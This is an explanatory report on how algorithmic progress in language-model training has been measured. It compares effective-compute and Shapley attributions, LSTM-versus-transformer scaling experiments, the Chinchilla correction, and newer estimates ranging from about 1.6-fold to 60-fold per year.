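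The exponents explain most of the gap. Nearly all of the fitted algorithmic progress increases effective data, which has a smaller exponent than effective parameters. A tenfold gain in effective data cuts the data term by 6.7%, while a tenfold gain in effective parameters cuts the parameter term by 17.4%. If the same 89,000-fold gain applied to parameters instead, the algorithmic share of the fall in loss would rise from 29% to about 50%.

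That change would also make loss fall much faster each year, so it would fit the data less well. It is more realistic to keep the yearly rate of 0.038 and move it from the data term to the parameter term. The algorithmic share of the fall in loss then stays at about 30%, but the efficiency gain drops from 89,000-fold to 62-fold, and the algorithmic share of effective compute drops from 45% to 23%. This is an extreme case, because the 90% interval for the yearly rate on parameters ends at 0.017. Still, it suggests that the split of the fall in loss is more robust than the split of effective compute, since the study's data provide little information about how progress divides between parameters and data.

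### Credit and cause

A Shapley share divides up the prediction of a fitted equation, so any error in the coefficients, including error from selection bias, carries over to the share. Even with perfect coefficients, the share wouldn't measure the effect of adding or removing better methods at a given scale. In the worked example, going without the better methods at the final scale would forfeit 26% of the fall in loss, while introducing them at the original scale would achieve 32% of it. For perplexity, the corresponding figures are 11% and 55%, and the Shapley share is 30%.

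The same caution applies to attribution methods in general. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed methods that divide a model's prediction among its inputs, and they point out that most measure associations relative to a chosen reference point. The results are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and researchers rarely state those assumptions.

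One important assumption is that developers would have scaled up just as much without the new methods. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer may have made it easier to use more compute effectively. If so, some of the gains listed in the table under parameter and data scaling happened because of a better algorithm.

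## Can compute and algorithms be separated at all?

For its headline rate, the study assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Later experiments suggest that the most important new method of the period, the transformer, saves a much larger proportion in large runs. If so, part of the gain depends on having both the new method and the extra compute, and any split between algorithms and compute has to assign that part by convention.

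### What the transformer and Chinchilla were worth

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's contribution by adding a factor to the preferred equation that lowers every transformer's predicted loss by the same percentage. The fitted reduction was 5.4%. They then calculated how much more compute an older architecture would need to make up the difference. This compute-equivalent gain has a median of 9.6 at 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. On a log scale, the median is about 23% of the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, or roughly two years of progress.

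The gain is 8.4 at 10^22 FLOP, so it seems to depend little on scale. But the equation gives transformers the same exponents as older architectures, so it could not have shown a strong dependence.

The other innovation they examined is a correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model. Two years later, the Chinchilla paper showed that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Ho and colleagues compared the lowest loss possible under each scaling law. They estimated that the correction is worth more at larger scales, with a gain of 1.25-fold for a model on the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6-fold for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model from 2022. The preprint gave a range of 2- to 4-fold.

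### Experiments with LSTMs and transformers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Most of them work at MIT FutureTech, and Neil Thompson co-wrote both papers.

They began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The gains were small:

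- 1.87-fold from moving the normalisation step, which keeps the network's internal values in a stable range
- 1.67-fold from the AdamW optimiser, compared with a simpler one
- 1.44-fold from a newer way of encoding word positions
- 1.17-fold from a newer activation function
- less than 5% from the choice of learning-rate schedule

If the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs, multiplied together, the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old part does more harm in a modern system than it did in its original one. Adding other papers' estimates for better datasets, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, brings the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000.

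They then trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate for each family. Above an assumed irreducible loss of 1.9, the best results followed these curves:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

A transformer with four of its components reverted to early designs had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern transformer. The large difference in scaling therefore comes from the change between the two architectures, and later refinements to the transformer hardly affected the exponent.

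With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a higher loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute. They compare this with a 60-fold gain that they credit to Ho and colleagues, who were citing an earlier comparison of translation models.

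For 2023 they use a training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes that don't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes supply 88% of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, all the progress together could be as little as 20-fold.

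Gundlach and colleagues' total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold figure. This understates the gap, because the 22,000-fold figure covers 2014 to 2023, while their total starts in 2012. Eleven years at the study's pooled rate would give a gain of about 200,000-fold, roughly 60 times their total.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The experiments are good evidence that transformers scale better than LSTMs over the range tested. The size of the advantage in 2023 is much less certain, because it is extrapolated far beyond that range. The fitted curves imply that an LSTM would need around 2 × 10^25 FLOP to match an early-style transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about eight orders of magnitude more compute than was used to train the largest LSTM in the experiments.

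Small errors in the exponents therefore change the total a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better with more tuning, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs.

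The total has also changed between versions. It is 6,930-fold in Gundlach and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract and was above 20,000-fold in an earlier version. The share from scale-dependent changes is more stable, at close to 90% in both the ICML abstract and the newest revision.

The gain from Chinchilla scaling depends on what developers would otherwise have done. Gundlach and colleagues assume they would have followed Kaplan's formula exactly. At PaLM's training compute, about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, that formula gives 2.3 trillion parameters and only 180 billion tokens, and correcting this allocation would yield a gain of about 26-fold. PaLM actually had 540 billion parameters and was trained on about 780 billion tokens. With those numbers, the loss formula behind the 26-fold estimate gives a gain of about 3.6-fold.

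### How one switch can look like steady progress

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a simple example of the problem. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute. If transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025, efficiency relative to LSTMs has risen tenfold in seven years, or about 39% a year (Byrnes puts it at 50%), even though the algorithms have not changed since 2018.

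This can show up as continuing progress in an equation with a date term if the exponents are wrong. Suppose the equation uses an exponent of 0.08 for both architectures, between the two measured values, and training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. With the transformer's true exponent of 0.093, the loss above the irreducible minimum falls by 12.3% a year. The shared exponent accounts for a fall of only 10.7%. The rest goes into the date term, and at an exponent of 0.08 it is equivalent to a 26% yearly gain in efficiency.

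Byrnes concludes that the eight-month halving time is "mostly a weird artifact of their methodology". The mechanism is real, but the example doesn't show how much of the estimate it explains. One of the study's alternative equations gives transformers their own exponents, which should remove much of this error. The pooled estimate includes results from that equation.

Even with the right exponents, the rate of progress depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with ever more compute, for which two different rates are both correct. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary dense transformers, which use the whole network for every token, stays at twofold, so its growth rate is zero.

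### How a Shapley split treats the joint gain

Suppose a developer moves from an LSTM trained with 10^17 FLOP to a transformer trained with 10^22. According to the fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 10^25.5 FLOP to match the new model, so effective compute, measured in LSTM terms, has grown by 8.5 orders of magnitude. Scaling up the LSTM alone would provide 5.0 of these, and switching to a transformer without scaling up would provide 1.6, while the remaining 1.9 require both changes.

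| Treatment of the joint gain | Compute's share | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|
| All to algorithms | 59% | 41% |
| Half to each (Shapley) | 70% | 30% |
| All to compute | 82% | 18% |

The usual effective-compute calculation credits physical compute with only its own 5.0 orders of magnitude and counts the rest as algorithmic, as in the first row. Using transformers instead of LSTMs as the reference produces the last row.

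With only two changes, Shapley's rule splits their joint gain equally. This is a reasonable way to share credit, but the equal split comes from the rule, not the data. Removing either change would eliminate the whole joint gain.

The study's Shapley shares don't even treat the joint gain this way. Because the preferred equation has no variable for architecture, it counts the extra benefit of scaling a transformer partly as parameter and data scaling and partly as data efficiency.

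### What remains of algorithmic progress

If scale-dependent changes account for most of the measured gain, progress at a fixed amount of compute must have been slower than the headline rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) isolates the part of Gundlach and colleagues' total that doesn't depend on scale, about 2.6-fold over 2012 to 2023, or 9% a year. This underestimates progress for small models because it entirely excludes the transformer, which helps at small scales too. The 20-fold total gain at 10^16 FLOP is equivalent to 31% a year over the same period.

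Byrnes arrives at a similar figure for recent years. Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. This excludes further gains from better data and from methods that allow longer contexts. Byrnes claims no expertise in training language models and bases the guess largely on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

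Tillman (2026), in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, uses an earlier version of those experiments to estimate that efficiency doubles every 13 months at a fixed 10^18 FLOP, compared with about every seven months when compute grows. Tillman gets the 13-month figure by spreading the 155-fold gain at that scale over 2017 to 2025. Gundlach spreads the same gain over 2012 to 2023, which gives a doubling time of 18 months.

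Tillman also argues that the experiments may understate how much algorithmic gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain, but one other paper estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another a 20-fold gain at 10^20, and in both the gain grows with compute.

None of this shows how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing. The past rate of improvement at fixed compute suggests that progress would be slower. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers developed methods suited to large scales because they expected to have more compute. With a fixed compute budget, they might have put more effort into methods that work well in small runs.

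In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho accepts much of the criticism and calls almost all existing estimates of software progress "misleading", including those from the 2024 study. Ho thinks that much of the measured gain came from better data, and that much of the rest may have come from scaling up a handful of innovations. But Ho also questions the long extrapolation in Gundlach and colleagues' paper, and notes that scale dependence can't easily explain why capabilities kept improving over the previous year even though training compute grew little. Ho's best guess is that the efficiency of all training, including post-training, improves tenfold per year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

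### Newer estimates

That guess is much higher than both the study's rate of about threefold a year and the rates from small experiments, but the estimates measure different things.

The slowest estimates of algorithmic progress come from experiments with small models. In the training contest that Gundlach analysed in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, efficiency rose 1.6-fold a year. That rate implies a 6.77-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, whereas the earlier experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain. Gundlach suspects that the experiments missed some innovations and that contestants also found tricks that don't carry over to larger models.

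Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied both the data and the model design. They combined public model designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on these combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain, and newer model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. Beren Millidge had already argued for the importance of data in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*.

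Multiplying Patel and Han's two gains predicts a 44-fold improvement, but their joint rate of 1.57-fold a year gives only about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying separate gains also overstated the combined gain in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Patel and Han caution that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from mediocre text, and that many model improvements were valuable because they made larger training runs possible.

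Studies of released models find faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale using results from 38 benchmarks. They estimated how capability rises with compute within three generations of Meta's Llama models, then attributed the remaining improvement among leading models to algorithms and data. Their central estimate is a sixfold gain per year, but it depends heavily on which Llama generation is used. The first two give fivefold and fourfold gains, and Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain. The method also assumes that progress is equally fast at every scale, and they say they had too little data to test this in detail.

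The fastest estimate is of catch-up progress, which Scher (2025), in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured as the yearly fall in the smallest training budget that reaches a given benchmark score. Between 2023 and 2025, the median reduction across score levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Results for single levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, and each is based on at most eight models. When a critic questioned the influence of two large models, Scher removed them, and the average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold.

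Catching up can be much faster than progress at the frontier because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Scher's measure doesn't count the compute that went into the larger model. The 2024 study left out models trained this way and all post-training, so Scher's result doesn't show that the study's estimated rate was too low for pre-training up to 2023.

| Estimate | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year |
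|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models on easy benchmarks, with newer public data and designs | 1.57-fold |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Small models reaching a fixed loss on fixed data | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss compared with LSTMs, extrapolated along rising compute | 2.1-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Leading models reaching a given capability score | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
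| Scher | Later models catching up to a given benchmark score | 16- to 60-fold |

Developers also differ at any given time in how much compute they need for the same capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* estimates that frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period its data cover and that shared algorithmic progress was 7.5-fold, while the compute needed for the same capability varies by up to 61-fold between developers. A rate based on leading models therefore depends partly on which companies are in the sample. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of its work on *AI software progress* included no estimate of the overall rate newer than Ho's.
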